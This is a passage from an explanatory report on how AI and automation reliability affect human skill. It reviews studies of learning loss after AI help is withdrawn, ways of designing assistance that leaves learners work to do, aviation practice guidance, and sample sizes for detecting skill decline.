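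An assistant also covers many tasks and may be good at one but poor at another. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers in which AI improved results on some consulting tasks and worsened them on others that seemed about as hard. A user who finds the assistant reliable on the tasks it does well has little reason to expect trouble on the others.

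### Right once and right every time

A single reliability figure hides much of this unevenness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 sets of four close variants, differing in details such as names or the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a single answer was right, and how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers.

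The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. The table shows an earlier and a later version of two models. The last column is the single-try rate raised to the 16th power, which is what the stricter score would be if errors occurred at random.

| Model | Single answer right | All 16 right | All 16 right if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
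| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |

All four models did better than the figures in the last column because their errors cluster on particular questions. This is clearest for GPT-6.2 Astra, which got 97.8% of questions right with one try and only 97.9% right at least once in four tries. A user who checked one of its wrong answers by asking again would almost always get another wrong answer.

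Two people using the same assistant can experience very different reliability. An assistant that is right 97% of the time on average might be right every time for one worker but wrong every time on a question that another worker asks each morning. The first worker gets no practice from its failures, while the second gets plenty, but only on that one question.

Users will also find it hard to learn where the errors are. When one of the 12 best models failed in a set of four questions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. A user who sees an assistant miscount the mugs in one picture therefore learns little about how it will do with the next. Users may also be misled by their own sense of which questions are hard, because people did best on questions about images and worst on mathematics and rule-following, while the models did the reverse.

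Wrong answers seldom come with a clear warning. The models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong responses, although some models expressed doubt more often than others. Most of these failures therefore don't meet Bainbridge's recommendation that automation should fail obviously.

An assistant's reliability also changes with each version and with its settings. Claude Fable's single-answer error rate fell by more than half between versions 5.1 and 5.2. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its stricter score on mathematics and rule-following fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on images fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A user who had learned when to check the model at one setting would have to learn again at the other.

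These scores don't show how often assistants err in ordinary work. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and almost three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. People aren't a perfect standard either, since individual testers, mostly because of slips, got only 91% of the original questions right, less than the best models did. The test also didn't measure what anyone learned from using the models.

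### Tests after the AI is gone

Researchers have run several trials in which some people use an AI assistant and then work without it. In one of the largest, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of roughly 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that these students did 48% better than the others during practice but 17% worse in an exam without AI.

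Another group practised with a version that gave hints instead of answers. In Trattner's summary, this version largely avoided the loss in the exam. That supports the idea that the student's share of the work matters, because hints leave the student to finish the problem. But it does not show that hints teach more than ordinary practice does. The comparison changed the kind of help and did not isolate the effect of the assistant's error rate.

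*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* extended this to adults in three experiments. Two used fraction problems and the third used reading comprehension questions. In each, some people practised with a chatbot, lost access to it without warning and then tried three more problems. Nobody lost points or pay for a wrong answer, and anyone could skip a problem.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after losing AI | Solved by people who never had AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped by people who never had AI |
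|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions 1 | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions 2 | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment's estimate of the harm is probably too high. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with the chatbot could meet that cutoff by copying its answers. This removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a test before anyone had AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

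People who lost the chatbot did worse partly because they gave up more often. If they had skipped problems as rarely as the other group, and solved the extra ones as often as those they did attempt, the gaps would have shrunk from 17 to about 11 points, from six to about four, and from 13 to about seven. By this estimate, giving up explains less than half of each gap. The true share is probably smaller, since people tend to skip the hardest problems. An operator in an emergency can't skip the problem, so the rest of the gap matters more for fallback skill.

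The practice lasted only minutes and the test followed immediately, but there is some evidence over longer periods. In a randomised trial, *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) found lasting losses in knowledge retention among undergraduates who had done coursework with AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* draws on millions of interactions with an online learning platform over almost three years after ChatGPT's release. It concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and what they learned from them. That study compared problems and settings where AI was easier or harder to use, without assigning anyone to use it.

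Programmers who learned with AI help also did worse when tested. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. According to a summary by the AI company Anthropic, those with AI averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those who had written the code by hand. The gap was largest on debugging, which programmers need when AI-written code fails. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

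The study included only 52 developers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.3 if the two groups were equal in size. The lower end would be about the same as the effect in the second fractions experiment.

In a larger trial, consultants who used ChatGPT neither gained nor lost knowledge compared with those who worked without AI. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group data science tasks outside their normal work. Half could use ChatGPT and were trained in it, and the other half were trained to use ordinary web resources. Among the 487 who finished, those with ChatGPT scored higher by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction.

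Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the two groups did about equally well. The consultants who had come close to professional data scientists in coding showed no more knowledge of it than colleagues who had done far worse. But both groups had spent only a few hours on the new tasks, and a test of five questions could easily have missed a small gain or loss.

Practice with AI can also improve unaided performance. In the lung cancer study by He and colleagues, novices who had trained with AI and then worked alone were right 71.0% of the time on average, compared with 67.8% for those who had never had it. The improvement was small, but the results in mathematics, reading and programming went in the opposite direction.

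The type of task may explain the difference, because a correct answer can show a novice what cancer looks like on a scan but not how to work out a fraction problem. The customer-support agents who got faster during outages also fit this pattern, since a suggested reply is an example of what they had to learn to write. But none of these trials randomly varied the type of task, and they also differed in their assistants, tests and participants.

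### Asking for answers and asking for help

In the trials, people who asked for finished answers usually did worst afterwards. In the second fractions experiment, people who had used the chatbot mainly for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had used it for hints and 77% for those who never had it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that, among Shen and Tamkin's developers, those who delegated the work to AI scored lowest. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* reports that people who delegated coding tasks completely gained some speed.

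However, people chose how to use the assistant, so these groups may have differed from the start. In the fractions experiment, people who had the chatbot but reported not using it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% among people who had no chatbot. Both groups had practised without help, so merely having access to the chatbot is unlikely to explain the 12-point difference. Those who ignored the chatbot were probably better at fractions or more determined. The initial test had only three easy problems and would not have revealed such differences.

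*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* looked more closely at how people divide the work. Its 124 participants solved puzzles by putting six objects in order according to five rules. In the middle phase, some could accept a small penalty to learn the correct position of one randomly chosen object. Everyone worked alone before and after this phase.

The researchers measured how many times people asked for help and what share of their time they spent thinking before they asked. The same person can seem reliant on help by one measure and independent by the other. Suppose two people each spend four minutes on a puzzle. One works alone for three minutes and then asks for three positions, while the other asks for one position after ten seconds. The first person asks for help three times as often but spends 75% of the time thinking before asking, compared with 4% for the second.

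Independent thinking predicted improvement. In the researchers' statistical model, a person whose share of independent time was one standard deviation above average improved by about a fifth more than an average person. The number of requests did not predict improvement, and its estimate was almost exactly zero.

This is still weak evidence that thinking first causes people to learn more. The 95% interval for the effect of independent time barely excluded zero, and it included zero after adjusting for how much each person had to pay for help. People who like puzzles may also think longer before asking for help and improve faster for other reasons.

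The experiment did assign the cost of help at random, which gives a fairer test. People with cheap help improved by 1.32 correct objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with no help by 1.95. This order fits the practice argument, but the difference between cheap help and no help was not significant by the usual standard. About 40% of the people who could ask for help never did, which would make any effect of access harder to detect.

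Trials that vary the form of help avoid self-selection. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) compared ways of responding to students' mistakes. Students did not reliably learn more from AI-written explanations than from just seeing the correct answer. They did learn more with a tutor that responded to each mistake with questions guiding them to the answer, but they also spent nearly twice as long practising, which could account for some of the gain.

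In an experiment on judging the nutrients in meals, Gajos and Mamykina (2022), as summarised by Trattner, found that people learned from an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. When people made their own decision and then saw a recommendation with its explanation, they learned no more than from being told whether they were right. So how much people read may matter less than whether the AI leaves them a question to answer.

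### Does a better assistant leave people less skilled?

None of the results so far shows what happens as an assistant becomes more accurate. In the fractions experiments, the researchers gave the chatbot the solutions, and in the puzzle experiment, the simulated assistant was always right. These trials show that help from a nearly perfect assistant can reduce what people do afterwards, but not whether a less accurate assistant would have done less harm.

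The consultants had a less dependable assistant. The task designers made sure ChatGPT would give wrong answers if consultants relied on it alone. Those consultants did no worse afterwards than people without AI, while people who lost an accurate chatbot did worse on fractions. Errors may have protected the consultants' learning, but other differences between the studies could also explain the results. The consultants were learning new technical work over several hours, whereas most people in the fractions experiments already knew how to do fractions, and the two tests measured different things.

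Dell'Acqua (2022) compared AI of different quality more directly in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment with recruiters. Recruiters with better AI put less effort into their decisions. Wiles and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that recruiters follow AI suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong. If effort keeps recruiters in practice, better AI should leave them less able to judge applicants alone. But Dell'Acqua measured effort and decisions while recruiters were working with the AI, so the results are evidence of complacency, not of lost skill.

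A survey offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 knowledge workers about their use of AI. Those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. The survey measured workers' trust in AI rather than its accuracy, and their own accounts of their thinking rather than their ability. Confidence in AI also may not be what reduced their critical thinking, since people who use AI mostly for routine work may have good reason to trust it and little need to think hard about its answers.

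Other experiments varied whether the AI was right, but measured only its immediate influence. In one by Shaw and Nave (2026), which Trattner also describes, correct AI advice raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points, while wrong advice lowered it by about 15. If those effects stayed the same at every level of reliability, the advice would raise accuracy on average whenever it was right more than about 38% of the time, far below the 70% threshold often cited for diagnostic automation. But people would probably follow an assistant less if it were mostly wrong, and the calculation ignores the time they would spend checking its advice.

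*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used an even sharper contrast in reliability. In one of its experiments, with 420 students, the assistant argued for the correct answer on either all four opening questions or none of them. Only some students got feedback on their answers, so the experiment could show whether people need feedback to notice a bad assistant. But the paper is about trust, and four questions would give students little opportunity to build a skill.

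Trattner's theory predicts that people who know an assistant can be wrong will check more of its answers and so learn more from practice. In Trattner's simulations, simulated people checked 57% of claims with an assistant that sometimes erred, compared with 16% when they believed it was always right. Three months later, the first group's unaided accuracy was typically 3.6 percentage points higher. These numbers follow from assumptions about how people check and learn. The advantage shrinks if people also learn a lot from explanations they read without checking the evidence. In some versions of the simulations, it reverses when people who have seen the assistant err pay less attention to later explanations.

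The puzzle experiment would be easy to adapt into a test because its assistant was simulated. Researchers could make the assistant give a wrong position on 0%, 10% or 30% of requests and compare how well people then solve puzzles alone. They would also have to keep the number of requests similar across groups, for example by giving everyone the same amount of help at set times. Otherwise, people with the worst assistant might ask for less help and get more unaided practice. The researchers who ran the experiment name AI accuracy as a subject for future work. An earlier experiment of theirs varied how informative the assistant was, but an assistant can reveal more or less of a solution without being wrong.

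### Whether people notice the loss

People can make up for lost skill only if they know they have lost it. A pilot who hasn't flown for a year knows they are out of practice, but Macnamara and colleagues argue that people who use AI may not realise they are losing skill, because they keep doing the job. A surgeon whose AI assistant helps to identify anatomy and choose the next step still operates every week, and the operations go well. The surgeon has stopped practising only some of the thinking, and can't tell from the results that this has happened.

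If AI makes a task feel easy and gives good answers, trainees may think they understand more than they do. Unlike the surgeon, they have never done the job without AI, so they have no earlier performance to compare with.

Macnamara and colleagues present this as a theory and report no experiment of their own. In 2024 they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect users' skill. The later trials have tested for skill loss much better than they have tested whether people notice it.

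In the puzzle experiment, the researchers used people's scores in the middle phase to predict how well they would do alone. The predictions were too high for those who had asked for help and too low for those who had not. An employer who judged staff by their work with AI would make the same mistake, and workers might make it about themselves. The experiment did not test whether people misjudge themselves, because the predictions came from a statistical model. The researchers asked participants how confident they had felt but did not analyse the answers.

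The consultants misjudged the AI rather than themselves. After the experiment, the researchers described problems that ChatGPT could not solve and asked the consultants how likely it was to solve them. Those who had used it gave estimates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those who had not. Hours of work with a fallible assistant had made them more optimistic about it, whereas the students in the ship experiments lowered their estimates when they saw the aid fail. The students were shown the correct answer after every case, but the consultants had to work out for themselves whether ChatGPT had misled them, as people often do in everyday use.

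Researchers could test the argument directly by asking participants to predict their scores just before an unaided test. If people who had practised with AI overestimated their scores by more than people who had practised alone, that would support Macnamara and colleagues. If both groups were equally accurate, people who had lost skill would know it. This matters because workers who know they are getting worse can ask for time to practise. If they don't know, their employer will find out only by testing them without the AI.

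## Can planned practice replace the practice that failures used to give?

An organisation whose automation rarely fails can keep its operators in practice with planned exercises. It can choose what they practise and when, give prompt feedback, and stop mistakes from doing damage. However, operators who know an exercise is coming don't have to notice that something is wrong, as they would in a real failure.

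The four views of reliability and skill suggest different practice plans. If operators lose skill through lack of practice, they need to do the work by hand regularly. If they learn from correct answers, they should see the right diagnosis after each exercise. If they keep only the skills they use, exercises have to cover the parts of the job that the machine now does. An employer willing to let operators lose some skills can limit practice to the essential ones.

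| Option | What operators practise | What they may miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled manual work | Ordinary cases from start to finish | Rare faults | Slower work and some extra errors |
| Simulator refreshers | Rare or dangerous faults | Details that the simulator leaves out | Equipment, instructors and time away from work |
| Simulated failures | Noticing that the automation is wrong | Kinds of failure that nobody thought to include | Writing new scenarios |
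| Deliberately limited assistance | The steps that the aid leaves to them | The steps that the aid still does | Slower work every day |
| Assistance designed to teach | Situations in which they have most to learn | Work with no help at all | Developing and testing the system |

### A practice schedule

Suppose operators have to diagnose a fault by hand ten times a year, or once every 25 working days, to stay competent. In the plant with 1,000 cases a year, a 99% reliable machine leaves about ten cases to diagnose by hand. A 99.9% reliable machine leaves one, so the other nine would have to come from planned sessions. At half an hour each, these sessions would take each operator four and a half hours a year.

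Nine sessions may not be enough, because failures don't happen at regular intervals. If they average one a year and occur independently, about 37% of years will have none. If five operators share the work, each will handle a failure only about once in five years. It would be safer to plan all ten sessions and treat any real failure as extra practice.

The schedule is also enough only if diagnosis is a single skill. If the plant has 20 kinds of fault and each operator has to practise every one of them every 25 days, each operator needs 200 sessions a year, or 100 hours. Few employers would pay for that, so most would have to find out which faults call for the same skills and which are dangerous enough to need their own sessions.

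Spreading the sessions out should help. An operator who practises every 25 working days has the weakest memory just before each session. Under the equation for practice and forgetting used earlier, with d at 0.6 and only the past year's sessions counted, their memory even then is about 1.8 times as strong as that of an operator who did all ten sessions together 250 working days ago. The second operator's memory stays above the first operator's lowest level for about 96 working days after the sessions, then falls below it.

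The 25-day interval is an assumption, and the right interval probably differs between skills. Short, frequent sessions may suit manual control, because people in the Delft experiment regained the skill within minutes after two months away. Diagnosis and procedures, which pilots seem to forget more easily, could need more time.

### Handing a task back for a while

A brief return to manual work can make people better at monitoring automation. In Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy's *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), people steered a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel, and watched for failures of an automated system that handled the engine display. The experimenters handed the engine task back to one group for ten minutes in the middle of the second of three 30-minute sessions. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly got it back.

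Everyone had detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, a small part of the 90-minute experiment, both groups detected significantly more. But the automation was running again when the experimenters measured this improvement, and it probably came from people paying more attention rather than gaining or recovering a skill.

Frequent handovers also seem to do little harm in the short term. In the first experiment in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 18 people went through a cycle four times: ten minutes doing a task by hand, ten with the task automated, and ten doing it by hand again. They did about as well after the automated periods as before, and six people who never had automation also performed about the same over the corresponding periods. With only six people for each automated task, the experiment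 could have missed a moderate loss, and people have little time to forget a skill in ten minutes.

Handing work back is one form of adaptive automation, in which tasks move between person and machine as conditions change. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. On average, it improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and safety-related measures, such as responses to failures, by about 0.30, and reduced workload by about 0.50. Because these averages combine systems that give people work back with systems that help them when they are busy, they don't show that handing work back produced the gains.

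None of the studies in the same review measured long-term skill retention, and only two tested how well people did the task by hand after using the automation. One found no significant difference between people who had used adaptive and fixed automation. The other suggested that adaptive automation slightly reduced manual performance, because it had handled critical parts of the task. Adaptive automation therefore doesn't keep people in practice unless it gives them the parts of the job they need to practise.

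Johnson found the smallest and least consistent gains when systems switched in response to a person's performance. People could find this stressful or feel that the machine was correcting them. A practice session planned for a quiet period avoids that problem and gives the operator time to think.

### What aviation regulators recommend

Airlines have more formal guidance on manual practice than most industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends in *Flightpath Management* (2022) that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on normal flights. Pilots should sometimes fly the whole departure and arrival this way, and potentially the entire flight. The captain decides when this is appropriate, based on the weather, traffic, time of day, crew experience and aircraft condition. The guidance is not legally binding, but the FAA lists it as active.

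It also recommends practising with different combinations of automation. A pilot might switch off the autopilot but leave the automatic throttle on, or switch off both along with the steering display. This fits the idea that people keep the skills they use, because a pilot who always leaves the steering display on gets little practice at working out the next movement from the basic instruments.

The nine-session schedule would need better evidence before an airline could require it on normal flights. The FAA advises against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. A fixed quota might also push pilots to fly by hand in poor conditions near the end of the month. But leaving every decision to the captain may give some pilots very little practice. An airline could record how often each pilot flies by hand and offer simulator time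 to those who do it least.

Simulators are better for practicing dangerous situations. US rules already require airlines to train pilots to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings and to prevent and recover from stalls, the situations that the crew of Air France 447 faced. The FAA warns that pilots know many of the standard hand-flown exercises well, so good results may not show their underlying skill. It recommends adding unexpected scenarios, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without automatic thrust, the steering display or guidance from air traffic control.

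The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious than the FAA about practice with passengers on board. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), EASA notes that the FAA's guidance allows extensive manual flying in normal operations, but says airlines should first carefully assess the conditions in which pilots can practise. It encourages manual flying in training and, when feasible, on normal flights, but these recommendations are not mandatory either.

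European airlines' policies range from using full automation at all times except take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. Researchers could compare the unaided skills of pilots at these airlines, but differences in routes, recruitment and training could also affect the results. A fairer test would randomly assign pilots within one airline to different amounts of manual flying and compare their unaided skills in a simulator a year later. Neither regulator's document cites such a trial.

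### Why not let the machine fail more often?

An employer could also get the nine missing cases by making the machine less reliable. With 1,000 cases a year, reliability would have to fall from 99.9% to 99% to produce nine more failures. If operators overlooked half of the extra failures, they would need 18 to get nine practice cases, and the other nine would go uncaught. Planned sessions provide the same amount of practice without the extra failures.

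Real failures are also poor lessons. They can happen when operators are too busy to learn from them, and the correct answer may remain unknown. Failures may make operators stop trusting the machine, as Bainbridge warned.

Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, tested whether less reliable advice helps people learn. In one experiment, 526 people explored a film database with a recommender system. In the other, 529 people had an adviser while playing repeated rounds of a game based on the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone took a knowledge test before and after. The experiments are unusual because they both varied reliability and measured learning.

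Less reliable advice on its own reduced learning. People with a simple, less reliable adviser scored an estimated 0.4 questions lower on the eight-question film test, and 0.5 lower on the 11-question game test, than people with a simple, accurate one. In the game, the less reliable adviser changed its recommendation almost every round, which made it hard for players to work out a good strategy. These results support the teaching argument. However, the effects were small, and knowing facts about a film database is very different from running a plant.

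Rodriguez still argues that an imperfect adviser can be useful if it stops people from trusting it too much. Giving people more control over the film recommender reduced learning by an estimated 0.53 of a question when its advice was accurate and by 0.35 when it was less reliable. But among people who saw explanations in the game, less reliable advice increased the loss from 0.46 to 0.61. In both experiments, people learned most from the accurate adviser without explanations or extra control.

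The strongest argument for imperfect automation comes from the second experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, which had a design similar to the 1993 complacency experiment described earlier. For some people, the automation caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either nine or 14, while for others it alternated between the two. As in the 1993 experiment, people with the alternating system did better, and they soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed.

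The experimenters then shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes. People who had used a constant system improved but still detected fewer malfunctions than those who had used the alternating one. Imperfect automation can therefore leave people better prepared for a breakdown, at least within the same session. The two groups had detected malfunctions by hand about equally well at the start, so the difference may have come from attention rather than skill.

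Yet the benefit again came from changes in reliability, not from extra failures. The alternating system was far less reliable than most employers would accept. It caught 72% of malfunctions on average, so even if people caught 80% of the rest, 5.6% of malfunctions would go unnoticed. A 99% reliable system misses 1% without human monitoring. To match that, people would have to catch about 96% of the malfunctions that the alternating system missed.

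Employers could create variety without adding errors by hiding the aid's diagnosis in a few cases, such as ten randomly chosen cases a year for each operator. The aid would keep running and show its diagnosis once the operator had recorded their own, or sooner if the plant approached a safety limit. Operators would practice diagnosing faults and then see an answer that is nearly always right, and the employer would have a record of their unaided accuracy. Most of these cases would be routine, so operators would still need a simulator to practice for rare faults.

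Hiding the aid's diagnosis gives people practice at the task but not at catching the aid's mistakes. Trainers can provide that practice with a simulated aid that misses some faults and misdiagnoses others. They need to include both kinds of error, because the Berlin students who had experienced only misses were no better at catching a wrong diagnosis.

### Assistance that leaves people something to learn

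Operators get far more practice from an aid that does less every day than from ten practice sessions a year. For example, the aid could show the relevant gauge readings and prompt the operator for a diagnosis before giving its own. Some evidence is encouraging. Mathematics students whose chatbot gave hints largely avoided a loss, but partial automation during training has not always helped.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reports an experiment in checking health claims that found no benefit from asking people to judge a claim before seeing the AI's verdict. Researchers assigned 552 US adults to one of three kinds of practice. One group saw the AI's verdict before judging, another saw the evidence and made an initial judgment before seeing the verdict, and the third practised with sources. After a median of eight days, 474 people returned and judged 16 new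 claims using evidence cards but no AI verdict.

People who judged first did no better than those who saw the verdict first. Their odds of a correct answer were 0.79 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). If people who saw the verdict first were right 70% of the time, those who judged first would be right about 65% of the time. The difference was not quite significant, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first did harm. People also practised on only ten claims, with an AI that was always right.

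Another approach is to require good habits at first and hope that they last. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025), people gathered evidence about how ships were moving, with help from a machine-learning aid. At first, they had to gather a lot of evidence and use the aid often. When they could choose, they did both less than the training had required, which suggests that employers can't rely on a short period of compulsory checking to make the habit last. They still performed better than they had in trials without the aid, but the aid itself could explain the improvement, so the result doesn't show that they had become better at judging ships alone.

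A more ambitious system chooses the situations from which a learner can gain the most. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) designed one for tasks, such as driving, in which a person and a computer can share the controls. An ordinary shared-control system blends the person's steering with an expert's. This makes the drive safer, but learners may not be able to tell which good results came from their own actions.

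The new system estimates how much a person can learn from each situation, such as entering a bend at a certain speed and position:

learnability = expected score with help − expected score alone

A sharp bend that the learner can manage only with help has high learnability. A straight road has low learnability because beginners can already drive it, and so does a hopeless skid, because help makes little difference. The system estimates these values from drives with and without help and rescales them to between 0 and 1.

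The system then compares several possible paths over the next short stretch. It scores each path by its average learnability and its expected success at the task, and takes the first step of the highest-scoring path. If both count equally, a path with a learnability of 0.2 and an expected success of 0.9 scores 0.55, while a path with 0.7 and 0.6 scores 0.65. The system therefore nudges the learner towards the second path, although the first would produce a better drive.

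It also gives less help where there is more to learn:

help = maximum help × (1 − learnability)

If the expert's share of control is capped at 80%, it falls to 20% when a situation's learnability is 0.75. The learner then does most of the driving and can see the results of their own actions.

The researchers first tested the system on simulated learners landing a spacecraft. These learners did better alone after training with the system than after training with ordinary assistance or none. The researchers then tested it in a driving simulator on 60 people, mostly university students, half of whom drove a racetrack while the other half practised parallel parking. In each task, ten people practised with the new system, ten with ordinary shared control and ten alone. Everyone drove without help before and after practising.

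On the racetrack, people who had used the new system improved their lap times about five times as much as those who had used ordinary shared control, but people who had practised alone improved significantly more than either group. Compared with those who practised alone, the new system's users did better at driving smoothly and following an expert's path, and had about half as many collisions during practice. The better method therefore depends on whether the aim is speed or smooth, safe driving.

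In the parking task, people who had used the new system improved more than both other groups. The differences were clearest when people parked from an unfamiliar angle, where the new system's users improved more than seven times as much as those who had used ordinary shared control. A ratio like this can be large partly because the other group hardly improved. During practice, the new system's users had fewer collisions than people practising alone but more than those with ordinary shared control.

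These results are promising for training beginners, but the experiments included no experienced operators trying to keep a skill. Each group had only ten people, who practised for two laps or four parking attempts. Srivastava and colleagues tested them immediately afterwards and left long-term retention to future work. The system may also suit simulators better than real equipment, because a plant manager would be reluctant to move a working plant towards a more instructive but less efficient state.

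### How many tests it takes to detect a loss

Without testing people unaided, an employer can't tell whether planned practice is working. Suppose operators at the plant used to diagnose 90% of test faults correctly without the aid. The approximate number of cases needed in each of two periods to detect a fall is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies before and after. The figure 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance threshold.

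| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Cases in each period | Operators needed, at ten cases each per period |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 680 | 68 |
| 80% | 200 | 20 |
| 70% | 60 | 6 |

An employer with 20 operators could therefore use the ten planned sessions a year to detect a fall from 90% to 80% across the whole team. An employer with five operators would get only 50 cases a year and would miss such a fall about seven times in ten, so a result that is not significant would offer little reassurance. The calculation assumes that cases are independent. If different people take part each year and some are much better than others, the employer may need more cases.

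Smaller teams can share tests with similar plants or combine results over several years. Besides checking whether each answer was right, they can measure things such as how long a diagnosis took or how far a reading strayed from its target. EASA similarly recommends that airlines use recorded flight data to track the number, size and pattern of deviations from normal precision. These measures can reveal a gradual decline before it leads to wrong answers.

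A short test can still identify an individual operator who has lost a lot of skill. Suppose operators take a test of 20 faults, and anyone with 15 or fewer correct answers gets extra training. An operator whose true accuracy is still 90% would have about a 4% chance of scoring that low. The chance would be 37% for an operator who had fallen to 80%, and 95% for one who had fallen to 60%. A small plant could run this test, though it would miss many moderate losses.

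A change in the difficulty of the test cases can look like a change in skill. To avoid this, half the operators can take one set of cases in the first year and another in the second, while the other half take them in reverse order. If accuracy on both sets is lower in the second year, the choice of cases is unlikely to be the reason.

To find out whether an AI tool caused a loss of skill, an employer also needs to compare the tool's users with people who practised in other ways. Trattner proposes a protocol for tools that help people check claims. Researchers measure what people can do without AI, then randomly assign them to see the AI's answer first, see the evidence first, practise without AI or do something unrelated. After perhaps 7 to 14 days, everyone judges new claims without AI. If people will use the tool repeatedly at work, the researchers should add later tests.

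Comparing practice with AI to ordinary practice shows which teaches more, and comparing it to no extra practice shows whether it teaches anything. In Trattner's invented example, people are right 70% of the time after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no extra practice. Practice with AI taught them as much as ordinary practice did, and left them ten percentage points more accurate than no extra practice. Without the group that had no extra practice, researchers might have concluded that people learned nothing from the tool.

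Researchers can also measure how much the tool helps at the moment of use by randomly making it available for some new claims and not others. The study of 552 people shows why the tool's availability has to be random. People who had seen the AI's verdict first during practice were right 88.6% of the time with the AI and 69.2% without it, but they always had the AI for the first four claims and never for the last four, so tiredness or practice could have affected the difference.

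The protocol needs many people, and Trattner gives no standard sample size because it depends on the task and on the smallest difference that matters. If one person in five drops out, researchers need to recruit 250 people to get 200 results. A small employer could leave out the test of immediate help and compare only two kinds of practice. It could also decide in advance how large a loss would matter, for example five percentage points, and conclude that the two kinds are equally good only if the results rule out a larger difference.

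Trattner's protocol does not vary how often the AI is wrong, but researchers could add this by varying the correctness of its advice independently of each claim's difficulty. They would have to use low-risk tasks. Trattner also advises against withholding a tool during real, high-stakes decisions from people who would normally be entitled to use it. A hospital could instead test its doctors on recorded examinations, and a chemical plant could replay old faults in a simulator.
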